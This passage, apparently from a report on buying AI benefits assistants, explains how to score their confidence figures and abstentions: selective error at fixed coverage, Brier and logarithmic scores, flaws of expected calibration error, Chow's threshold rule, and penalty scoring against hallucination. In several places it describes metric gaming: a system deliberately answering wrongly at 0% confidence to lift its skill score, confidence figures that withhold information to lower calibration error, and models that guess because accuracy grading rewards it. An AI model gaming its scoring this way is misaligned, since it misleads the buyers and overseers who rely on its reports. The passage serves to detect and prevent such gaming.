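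The system can make two kinds of error. A false match lets someone through on another person's passport, and a false non-match turns away the rightful holder. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Either rate means little by itself, because a vendor could report no false matches for a gate that rejected everyone.

Buyers can compare systems by holding one error rate constant. A border agency might require a false match rate of at most 1 in 100,000 and compare vendors on false non-matches at that setting. If one system then turns away 1% of rightful holders and another 3%, the first will send 100 of every 10,000 honest travelers to an officer and the second will send 300. The agency can choose between them on this difference because both are equally hard to fool. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reports results in this form, after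 testing vendors' algorithms on photographs the vendors have not seen.

Selective error and coverage can work the same way. A wrong answer from the benefits assistant is like a false match, and abstaining on a question it would have answered correctly is like a false non-match. The agency can compare selective error at a fixed coverage, or coverage at a fixed selective error.

At 88% coverage, Bid B's selective error is 3.4%. To match that coverage, Bid A's system would have to abstain on 120 of the 1,000 questions. If it reports 99% confidence on every answer, it has no basis for choosing which questions to drop, so on average it would drop 108 right answers and 12 wrong ones. That would leave 88 wrong answers out of 880, and its selective error would still be 10%. Comparing the bids at the same coverage shows that the confidence signal is useless, which headline accuracy would not show.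 The same test would also show if A's system had a good signal and its vendor had simply switched abstention off.

Unlike the error rates used in face recognition, selective error depends on the mix of cases. Testers calculate the false match rate only on pairs of photographs of different people, and the false non-match rate only on pairs of the same person, so neither rate changes if more impostors turn up at the gate. But suppose a system gets 2% of its answers wrong on routine questions and 10% on complex ones. If nine in ten of its answers are to routine questions, its selective error is 2.8%. If only half are, it is 6%. An agency that borrows the method must therefore also specify the mix of questions. Otherwise the vendor could easily blame the mix for missing the limit, or meet the limit by including more routine questions.

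Even then, the method supplies only two of the five parts, the quantity and the form of the pass rule. A public test like the American one can add cases and an independent tester, but the buyer has to write the consequence into the contract.

### Wind forecasts: trials before the contract, incentives after it

Power companies and grid operators buy forecasts of how much electricity wind farms will produce. Many of these forecasts are probabilistic. A vendor might forecast an 80% chance that a wind farm's output at noon will be between 40 and 70 megawatts.

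IEA Wind's *Recommended Practice on Renewable Energy Forecast Solution Selection* is the main guide to buying renewable energy forecasts. Researchers, forecast vendors and users wrote it under the International Energy Agency's wind energy program. The first edition appeared in 2019, and the second, in 2022, added guidance on selecting and evaluating probabilistic forecasts.

In IEA Wind's guidance, buyers design a trial before choosing a vendor. *Execution of Benchmarks and Trials* (2022) covers how to set up and run a trial of competing forecasts, and a further part covers evaluation, which should be representative, significant and relevant. A trial held only in calm summer months would not represent winter storms. A small lead over two weeks might be luck, and so not significant. A score averaged over all hours might not be relevant to a grid operator who mainly fears sudden drops in output.

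All three requirements also apply to the benefits assistant. The agency could give both bidders the same questions from its caseload, with enough questions to tell a real difference from luck. It could then score the bidders by the cost of their wrong answers and referrals, as in the two-bid example.

The choice of score also affects what the vendor produces. The IEA Wind guidance encourages users to check whether their performance criteria give the vendor an incentive to improve the forecasts users value most. Suppose a storm is approaching a wind farm that is producing 90 megawatts. There is a 70% chance that output will stay at 90, and a 30% chance that the turbines will shut down to avoid damage, cutting output to zero. The contract pays the vendor according to its average error in megawatts and requires the forecast to be a single number.

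The vendor's best forecast is 90 megawatts, which gives an expected error of 0.3 × 90 = 27 megawatts. If it forecast the average outcome, 63 megawatts, to hint at the danger, its expected error would rise to 0.7 × 27 + 0.3 × 63 = 37.8 megawatts. A vendor that wants to be paid therefore has a reason not to hint at the shutdown, even though the operator would want to know about it. A contract that specifies only headline accuracy has the same flaw. If the contract asked for probabilities and scored them with a proper scoring rule, the vendor could report the 30% risk without losing money.

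Here too, a good trial has to reward ranges for being narrow as well as calibrated. Two vendors might both give ranges that contain the actual output 80% of the time, but if one's ranges average 20 megawatts wide and the other's average 50, the first vendor's are much more useful for deciding how much backup power to arrange.

The guidance offers methods for choosing the quantity and the cases, and for testing by the buyer, but no universal pass rule. Any incentives it recommends bind a vendor only if the buyer puts them in a contract. IEA Wind (2024) complained that there were still no standards for designing or evaluating forecast solutions, though the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, had begun work on one in 2023.

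Wind forecasts are also easier to check than answers about benefits. A meter at the wind farm records the actual output, so a buyer can score every forecast at almost no cost and adjust the vendor's payments all year. Somebody who knows the rules has to decide whether an answer about benefits was right, so checking every answer could cost the agency as much as referring every question to a specialist. It would be cheaper to test the system thoroughly before paying for it and check smaller samples afterwards.

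## Scoring stated probabilities

The wind power contract in the earlier example paid the vendor by its average error in megawatts, so the most profitable forecast left out a 30% risk of a shutdown. A proper scoring rule removes that incentive because the vendor gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. An agency buying a benefits assistant can apply such a rule to the confidence figure beside each answer if someone can determine whether the answer was right.

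In the formulas below, p is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### The Brier score

The Brier score of one answer is (p − y)². A system's Brier score is the average over all n answers, where Σ means "add up":

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. An answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

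To see why the rule is proper, suppose the vendor believes that an answer has probability q of being right and must choose the figure p that the system will state. With probability q the answer is right and scores (1 − p)². Otherwise it scores p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The choice of p affects only the term (p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the vendor does best only by reporting honestly.

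For example, a vendor that believes the probability is 0.7 and states 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If it states 0.9 to look more impressive, it expects a worse score of 0.21 + 0.2² = 0.25. Stating 0.5 would give the same expected score as stating 0.9.

This no longer holds if the contract scores the plain gap between p and y, without squaring it. A vendor that honestly states 70% then expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but it can lower its expected score to 0.30 by stating 100%. An agency that asked for "the smallest average gap between confidence and outcome" would reward vendors for overconfidence.

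### The logarithmic score

The other well-known proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is −ln(p) for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm. The vendor that believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.61 if it states 0.7 and 0.76 if it states 0.9. The two rules differ most in how they score a wrong answer given with near certainty.

| Confidence stated in a wrong answer | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
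|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

The steep penalty has some appeal for eligibility advice, where a caseworker is unlikely to check an answer marked 99.9%. But it has no upper limit, so a single wrong answer at 100% makes the average penalty infinite, however good the other answers are. That answer might be marked wrong only because the agency's answer key is mistaken. A sensible vendor would refuse such a term or charge for the risk.

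The contract could cap the logarithmic score's penalty by treating probabilities above 99% as 99% and those below 1% as 1%. The rule stays proper, and the worst possible score for one answer becomes 4.61, but the vendor no longer has a reason to distinguish 99% from 99.9%. The Brier score is easier to put in a contract because it needs no cap.

### When the system chooses the answer

The proof above assumes the answer is fixed, but a language model chooses its own answer. It can exploit this by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns a perfect Brier score of 0 for that question.

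In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prevent this in training by giving the model one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier score. If the model has probability q of being right and states that probability, its expected score is q − q(1 − q) = q². This rises with q, so the model scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score doesn't work here because its penalty is unbounded. A model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points for an honest attempt and 0 for deliberate nonsense stated with 0% confidence. A buyer can close the same loophole by adding the error rate to the Brier score or by setting a separate minimum accuracy.

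Scoring also needs a rule for abstentions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models on four-choice questions, counts a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that refuse mostly on hard questions. Free-text questions about benefits have no such guessing rate, so the agency could instead require the system to log its best answer and confidence for every test question it refers. The agency could then score those answers with the rest.

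### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. A short derivation isolates each one.

Group the answers by stated confidence. In group k the system states pₖ, and a share oₖ of the answers is right. The group makes up a share wₖ of all answers. The algebra of the earlier proof applies with oₖ in place of q, so the average score within the group is (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). Averaging over the groups gives

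Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² + Σ wₖoₖ(1 − oₖ)

Let o be the share of all answers that are right, which is the weighted average of the oₖ. The last sum then equals o(1 − o) − Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)², and so

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

Statisticians call these three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration and should be low. Resolution measures how much the groups differ in accuracy and should be high. Uncertainty depends only on the system's overall accuracy.

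Suppose three systems each answer 1,000 questions and get the same 850 right. The first states 85% confidence on every question. The second states 95% on 800 questions, of which it gets 760 right, and 45% on the other 200, of which it gets 90 right. The third splits the questions the same way but is overconfident, stating 99% on the 800 and 60% on the 200.

| | Always 85% | 95% or 45% | 99% or 60% |
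|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.0058 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |
| Brier score | 0.1275 | 0.0875 | 0.0933 |

The system that always states 85% is calibrated, but its stated probabilities can't help the agency tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. The same was true of the system that stated 90% for every answer in the two-bid example. With either of the other two systems, the agency could refer the 200 low-confidence questions to a specialist and cut selective error from 15% to 5%.

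A calibration requirement alone would therefore accept the useless system and might reject the exaggerating one. The Brier score ranks the exaggerating system higher, which is the right order for the agency. The vendor can also easily correct the exaggeration by relabeling 99% as 95% and 60% as 45%, but relabeling can't help a system that gives every answer the same probability.

A raw Brier score still needs a baseline for comparison. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) points out that a low score is easy to get when the outcome is nearly always the same, and gives the example of a rain forest forecaster who predicts a 95% chance of rain every day. A benefits assistant that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% would score 0.0475, better than any score in the table, even though its stated probabilities would not distinguish right answers from wrong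 ones.

The remedy is to compare the system with a base-rate forecast, which states the system's overall accuracy beside every answer. Its Brier score is simply o(1 − o), the uncertainty term. The improvement over it, which forecasters call skill, is

skill = 1 − Brier score ÷ o(1 − o)

In the table, the system that always states 85% has a skill of 0%. The well-calibrated system that sorts its answers has 31%, and the exaggerating one has 27%.

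### Expected calibration error

Vendors and researchers often report expected calibration error (ECE) instead. A tester calculates it in four steps:

1. Divide the confidence scale into ranges, called bins.
2. In each bin, find the average stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.
3. Take the gap between the two, ignoring its sign.
4. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

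Here is the calculation for another system that gets 850 of 1,000 questions right.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap (points) | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 55% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 65% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 80–90% | 300 | 85% | 91% | 6 | 1.8 |
| 90–100% | 400 | 95% | 98% | 3 | 1.2 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 6.0 percentage points. But if the tester merges the two middle bins, the new bin has an average confidence of 81.0% and a share right of 80.6%, and the ECE falls to 2.4 points. With one bin for the whole scale, the ECE is zero. The system is overconfident below 80% and underconfident above it, and the two errors cancel in wide bins. A vendor that promised "a calibration error below 3%" without naming the bins could choose bins that meet the target.

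The choice of bins can also reverse comparisons between systems. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the ECE of many versions of an image classifier on 5,000 test images. Switching between 5 bins and 2,000 changed whether the more accurate versions looked better or worse calibrated.

Narrow bins cause the opposite problem. They contain few answers, so luck can make a calibrated system look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system states 80% on 20 answers. On average it will get 16 right, but luck will often make that 14 or 18, and either result is a gap of 10 points. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions add up across bins instead of canceling. The average gap from luck alone is about 7 points with 20 answers in the bin and 0.7 points with 2,000.

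Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, using 200 cases and 15 bins. ECE was consistently well above zero, although the true calibration error was zero. They found this bias to be worst for perfectly calibrated models, so a small test overstates error most for the vendors that should pass.

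The best number of bins grows with the size of the test. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, the bias becomes negligible only when there are far fewer bins than cases. Roelofs and colleagues got more accurate results by putting the same number of cases in each bin, and by estimating and subtracting the contribution of chance.

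*V-ECE* (2026) instead estimates miscalibration by learning a correction to the stated confidence and measuring, on separate data, how much the correction improves the score. On average, a badly learned correction can make this estimate too low but not too high, so the buyer risks missing some miscalibration.

Even an accurately measured ECE can lead a buyer to think confidence figures are nearly perfect when they are only slightly better than a base-rate forecast. Damani and colleagues trained a small language model on questions that need facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. Their method reduced ECE from 0.37 with ordinary training to 0.03, at almost the same accuracy. The model was right 62.1% of the time, so a base-rate forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.235. The model's score was 0.21, a skill of about 11%. This was still a large gain over ordinary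 training, which had a Brier score of 0.37, much worse than the base-rate forecast.

### Why honest figures can look worse

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) examined the common measures for sequential forecasts, where each outcome becomes known before the next forecast. It found that ECE and nearly all the others were far from truthful.

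In one example, events come in blocks of three: a fair coin toss, something that certainly won't happen, and something that certainly will. An honest forecaster states 50%, 0% and 100%. If the coin comes up heads 160 times in 300 blocks (53%), the forecaster's ECE is 1.1 points through bad luck.

A dishonest forecaster also states 50% for the toss. It then states 50% for the impossible event if the toss lands heads, or for the certain event if it lands tails. Each block now contains two forecasts of 50%, exactly one of which comes true, so the ECE is zero even though the forecaster has lied 300 times. The Brier score is worse for the dishonest forecaster, at 0.167 compared with 0.083 for the honest one.

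Haghtalab and colleagues propose calculating the error on a random subset of the forecasts. A dishonest forecaster then can't know which of its past errors will count, so it can't reliably cancel them. Under this method, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve.

An agency can prevent the block-by-block trick more simply by revealing no results until the system has answered every question, but this does not make ECE truthful. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, proved that replacing all of a forecaster's figures with their average never raises its ECE, whatever the outcomes. The same holds for binned ECE and several more sophisticated measures.

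The reason is that the gap between the overall averages can't exceed the average of the gaps in the separate bins. The system in the bin table has an average confidence of exactly 85%. If it stated 85% for every answer, its ECE would fall from 6.0 points to zero, but its figures would become useless. Even a perfectly calibrated system can lower its measured error this way, because when its figures vary, chance can produce a gap in every bin. ECE therefore inherently rewards vendors for withholding information.

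### A truthful calibration measure and its limits

Hartline and colleagues also constructed a calibration measure that is exactly truthful, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). The calculation is short:

1. Choose a boundary, such as 70%, and split the answers into those below it and those at or above it.
2. In each group, add up p − y over all the answers, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by n².
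4. Repeat for every boundary between 0% and 100%, and take the average.

Unlike ordinary binned measures, ATB does not divide each group's total by the group's size. Because the variances of independent outcomes add up, luck therefore contributes Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) ÷ n² to the expected result however the answers are grouped, where qᵢ is the true probability that answer i is right. The rest of the expected result is zero for an honest forecaster and can't be negative for anyone else, so a forecaster gains nothing by lumping answers together.

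Misstating probabilities may not worsen the expected ATB. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a test with two questions, whose true probabilities are 25% and 75%. Stating 50% for both gives an expected ATB of 0.094, the same as stating the true probabilities.

Honest probabilities do get a better ATB on average when the test questions are drawn at random, but only slightly. The expected ATB of a calibrated system is its Brier score divided by n. On 1,000 questions, the two calibrated systems in the earlier table have expected ATBs of 0.0001275 for the one that always states 85% and 0.0000875 for the one that sorts its answers. This difference is much smaller than the chance variation in ATB between tests, so a single test could easily rank the useless system first. The Brier scores of the same systems differ by 0.04, more than six times the standard error of that difference.

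The proof that ATB is truthful also assumes that outcomes are independent. A benefits assistant that misreads the rule on medical transport might get every question about bus fares wrong, and a test with many such questions would violate the assumption.

ATB also applies to the probability of a fixed yes-or-no event. Lu and colleagues show that such a measure is no longer truthful when applied to a system's confidence in an answer it chose itself, because switching answers changes the event. They restore truthfulness by adding a small penalty for wrong answers, equal to the error rate divided by n. But they caution that their results on ranking systems assume near-perfect calibration, which language models often lose in the later stages of training.

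*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, August 2026) proves that no calibration measure for sequential forecasts can be exactly truthful if it must also approach zero for calibrated forecasters and stay above zero for miscalibrated ones as the number of forecasts grows.

Their argument relies on very unlucky histories. Suppose an honest forecaster states a 50% chance of heads for each of 20 fair coin tosses, and all 20 come up tails. If the next 20 events are certain to happen, the forecaster could make its record look perfect by stating 50% for those too, because half of its 50% forecasts would then have come true. The chance of 20 tails is about one in a million, so the expected gain from this plan is tiny but not zero.

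Gokul and colleagues also show how to make the incentive to lie almost negligible. Their method subtracts an allowance for sampling error from an ordinary calibration measure, then adds a small multiple of the Brier score. The Brier score is truthful even for sequential forecasts, but it isn't a calibration measure because it doesn't approach zero for every calibrated system. For example, the system that states 95% or 45% will stay near 0.0875 however long the test. A buyer should not mind this, because the remaining score reflects real doubt about the answers, and a system with less doubt would be worth more.

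### What to write into the contract

The main measure should be the skill defined above, which compares the system's Brier score with that of a base-rate forecast. Skill rewards both calibration and resolution, and it does not require sorting the probabilities into bins. The definition should state that the base rate is the system's own accuracy on the test and that the score covers every test question, including those the system refers.

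Taking the base rate from the same test makes the score slightly improper, because each right answer changes both the score and the base rate it is compared with. For a system that is right on about 85% of 1,000 questions, this shifts the vendor's best report by less than 0.2 of a percentage point, which is negligible. A pass mark or a prize can distort reports more, since a vendor that only needs to reach a threshold may gain by gambling.

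A skill requirement also needs a minimum accuracy alongside it. Suppose the system that states 95% or 45% gave deliberately wrong answers to its 200 harder questions, with 0% confidence in each. Its accuracy would fall from 85% to 76%, but its skill would rise from 31% to 79%, because 0% would be exactly the right probability for those answers. A minimum accuracy of 80%, counting the logged answers to referred questions, would prevent this.

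Very accurate systems need a larger test. If only 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the skill score depends largely on the confidence stated in those 10, and a different set of 10 errors could change it considerably.

The agency should still ask for a calibration curve as a diagnostic. The curve plots the share of right answers against stated confidence. With 1,000 answers, the agency could reasonably sort them by confidence and split them into ten groups of 100. Unlike a single score, the curve shows where the system is overconfident. If answers given with about 95% confidence are right only 85% of the time, the agency can ask the vendor to correct that range and can warn its caseworkers in the meantime.

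The curve is a poor pass rule for the same reasons as ECE. An agency that still wants a limit on ECE should fix the bins and the number of cases in advance. It should also simulate what a perfectly calibrated system would score on a test of that size, since a lower limit would fail even such a system by chance.

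## Setting a confidence threshold, an error limit and a minimum answer rate

Calibrated confidence figures show how likely each answer is to be wrong, but someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough. A buyer can work out this confidence threshold from its own costs.

### A threshold from the agency's costs

In the two-bid example, a wrong answer costs the benefits agency $80 and a referral to a specialist costs $8. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p) × $80 on average. Answering is cheaper than referring when

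(1 − p) × 80 < 8, which means p > 1 − 8/80 = 90%

In general, the system should answer only if its confidence exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the cost of an abstention to the cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs $80 and each abstention leads to an $8 referral, the threshold is 90%. An answer at 95% confidence has an expected cost of $4, so the agency should take it. At 80% confidence, the expected cost is $16, twice the cost of a referral.

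This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who published an analysis of it in 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the modern form, in which a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of c, so the system abstains when its confidence is 1 − c or lower.

The costs need careful estimates because they determine the threshold. If specialists get 5% of the referred questions wrong, a referral costs $8 + 0.05 × $80 = $12 on average, and the threshold falls to 85%. If specialists make no errors but a wrong answer about one type of question costs $400, because a family loses a month of food benefits, the threshold for that type is 98%. A contract can set different thresholds for different types of question.

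Chow's rule also tolerates some miscalibration. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. The exaggerating system in the last section, which stated 99% instead of 95% and 60% instead of 45%, would still make every decision correctly at a threshold of 90%. But a system that stated 92% for answers that are right 80% of the time would give answers it should withhold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using the rule when the confidence scores are only estimates, as a language model's always are. The agency should therefore treat 90% as a starting point and check on test questions that answers with scores just above it are right at least 90% of the time.

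### The argument against grading by accuracy

A confidence threshold is of little use if the vendor has built a system that tends to guess rather than abstain. Kalai and colleagues argued in September 2025 that most models are built to guess.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, the stage when it learns to predict text. A county's exception to a benefits rule, published once in a manual, is a similar kind of fact. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but developers judge their models by benchmark scores. Under accuracy grading, an abstention earns nothing, while a guess with any chance of being right earns something on average. Of the ten influential benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for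 "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but an honest abstention could still score below an answer containing made-up facts.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong. Each abstained on the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks first on accuracy. With instructions to always guess, however, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first comparison was not due to knowing less.

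The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a threshold t in the question and score accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A system with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points for answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold. Some human exams work in a similar way, including the American SAT in earlier years.

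The table shows the two bids' scores at four thresholds. Bid A gets 900 questions right and 100 wrong, and Bid B gets 850 right and 30 wrong.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain accuracy) | 0 | 900 | 850 |
| 50% | 1 | 800 | 820 |
| 75% | 3 | 600 | 760 |
| 90% | 9 | 0 | 580 |

At the agency's threshold of 90%, A scores 0 because its 100 wrong answers cancel its 900 right ones. A system that abstained on every question would also score 0, which fits the earlier finding that A costs as much as sending every question to a specialist. With these costs, each point is worth $8, the price of one referral, so B's 580 points equal the $4,640 it saves compared with having no system.

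Anyone writing these penalties into a contract should calculate them from the formula, because the 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, apparently by mistake. The 2026 version gives the correct figure, 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at about 67%.

### Objections to penalty scoring

One objection is that no single penalty fits every use. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, gives the example of a wrong birthday, which is usually harmless but could be dangerous if a hospital uses it to verify a patient's treatment. Kalai's answer is to state the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it. This works better in a contract than on a public benchmark, because the agency knows how serious an error is in its own work, while a benchmark's designer has to pick one penalty for everybody.

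Scoring may also be only one cause of hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two complementary explanations. One is a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The other attributes hallucination to training on human ratings, since raters prefer answers that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The ratings explanation is harder to dismiss, and if it is right, changing how benchmarks are scored would leave part of the problem in place. An agency doesn't have to settle this, because penalty scoring changes which system it buys regardless of why the losing system guessed.

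In practice, models may ignore the stated penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medical and science questions, with penalties from 1 to 100 stated in the prompt. The models hardly ever abstained, and their expected scores soon fell below zero as the penalty grew. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues found that four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, abstained more as the threshold rose. But all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

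Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested how the wording of the instructions and the confidence threshold each affected abstention in 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Larger models may do better, but a high abstention rate does not prove that a system follows its threshold.

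The agency should require software outside the model to compare a calibrated confidence figure with the threshold and withhold the answer if the figure is too low. A vendor's assurance that the system's instructions include "answer only if 90% confident" isn't enough. When Moon used external software this way, the models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, so the threshold did control coverage. But after calibration on one set of trivia questions, the same method applied to another set at 75% scored worse than abstaining on everything, so the vendor needs to calibrate on questions like the agency's.

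Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained is crude. A reply such as "Probably deductible, but check the county manual" could go in any of the three. The categories are still usable if the contract specifies in advance how graders will treat hedged answers.

### How far benchmarks have adopted it

Adoption has been partial. The one-point penalty in AA-Omniscience, described earlier, matches a confidence threshold of 50%. Artificial Analysis (2025) justified the penalty by saying that a model should never make up facts, but accepted that attempts that might fail are still useful in other work, such as coding.

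Omniscience now does less to discourage guessing in the firm's headline index, which combines many tests. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that accuracy and the hallucination rate each counted for 6.25% of the total in version 4. In the current version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Bid B would still lead under the smaller weight, with 12.5 of the 15 percentage points to Bid A's 9. But another test in the index, HLE-Diamond, gives credit only for correct answers.

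Some developers now report net scores. Anthropic disclosed that, on factual questions answered from memory, its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score. If that score subtracts one point per error, the extra wrong answers slightly outnumbered the extra right ones. An agency with a penalty of 9 points per error would see a much larger decline, so it should ask vendors for the counts of right, wrong and abstained answers and calculate its own score.

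### Selective error at each coverage

Those counts describe a system at one threshold. To show results across a range of thresholds, researchers plot selective error against coverage in a risk-coverage curve. To draw it, a tester sorts the answers from most to least confident and calculates selective error for the top 40%, the top 60% and so on.

The table below shows figures that Bid B's system might produce on the 1,000 questions. The fourth column gives the error rate for only the questions added since the previous row.

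| Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective error | Error among added questions | Cost of errors and referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | 0.8% | 0.8% | $5,040 |
| 60% | 9 | 1.5% | 3.0% | $3,920 |
| 80% | 23 | 2.9% | 7.0% | $3,440 |
| 88% | 30 | 3.4% | 8.8% | $3,360 |
| 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 58.3% | $8,000 |

Of the settings shown, the bid's 88% answer rate costs the agency the least. At lower rates, the agency pays specialists to answer questions that the system would have got right often enough, and at higher rates, most of the extra answers are wrong.

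Researchers often reduce the curve to a single number, the area under it, where lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that this area is the average selective error over all coverages. That average doesn't help an agency that plans to run its assistant at about 80% coverage, because it gives the error at 20% coverage equal weight.

Suppose a third bidder, C, offers a system that makes a few very confident mistakes but is otherwise better at recognizing hard questions. The average of the five selective errors below roughly approximates the area.

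| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid B | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 10% | 3.1% |
| Bid C | 4.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 10% | 4.1% |

At 80% coverage, B gives 23 wrong answers and C gives 16, so choosing B would cost the agency $560 more for every 1,000 questions, even though B has the better average.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that selective error gives confident mistakes too much weight, and proposes dividing the wrong answers by all questions instead of only the answered ones. With these figures, the change narrows the gap to 2.7% for B and 2.9% for C. B still scores better because the new measure also averages over settings that the agency won't use.

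The area is also awkward as a contract term because a vendor could calculate it in two ways and choose the lower figure. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), which divided its data into five test sets, cautions that the area for the pooled results can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate areas.

Specifying a point on the curve is simpler. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports error at fixed coverages of 80% and 90%, alongside the area under the curve. *When should we trust the annotation* (2026), on identifying molecules, reports the coverage a system reaches at a target error rate. It also checks on separate data that the error stays within the target, which matters because a threshold tuned on one set of questions may let through more errors on another.

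### Why an error limit needs a coverage floor

If the agency sets only a 1% limit on selective error, Bid B's vendor can meet it by raising the threshold until the system answers only the easiest 40% of questions. The specialists would then get 600 of every 1,000 questions instead of 120, and the agency's costs would rise from $3,360 to $5,040. A vendor can meet almost any error limit this way if the easiest questions are easy enough.

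A minimum answer rate prevents a system from meeting its error limit by declining too many questions. The agency can base the minimum on how many referrals its specialists can handle. If they have time for 150 in every 1,000 questions, the minimum is 85%. Policy refusals should count as unanswered, since the specialists have to deal with them too. The agency may also want a separate minimum for complex questions. If 700 of the 1,000 are routine and 300 complex, a system could reach 80% overall by answering every routine question and only a third of the complex ones.

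### The least certain answer and the average answer

A 90% threshold is a different requirement from a 10% error limit, because the threshold sets the minimum confidence for each answer and the error limit caps the average error rate across all answers. If B's system is well calibrated and follows a 90% threshold, its least certain answers are wrong about 10% of the time, but most are much less likely to be wrong, and the average error rate is 3.4%. An agency that set the error limit at 10% to match the threshold would have to accept Bid A.

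*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's version of this point. On a graph of errors against abstentions, the slope at any setting equals the highest risk of error that setting allows in an answer. At the agency's best setting that risk is 10%, so answering ten more questions would add about one wrong answer.

An error limit without a confidence threshold allows the opposite mistake, which is answering questions that should be referred. Suppose a system answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 16 wrong, under a contract with an error limit of 5% and a coverage floor of 85%. To reach the floor, the vendor lets the system answer 50 more questions at 50% confidence, and it gets 25 of them wrong. Selective error is now 41 out of 850, or 4.8%, so the system meets both requirements. Those 50 guesses cost the agency $2,000, while referring the questions would have cost $400.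 Because a floor set too high can force a vendor to guess, the agency should look at the curves from a trial before setting one.

### Three ways to specify

The agency can write its requirement as an error limit with a minimum answer rate, as a minimum penalty score, or as a maximum expected cost. The comparison below uses the 5% error limit and 80% minimum answer rate suggested earlier for the benefits assistant.

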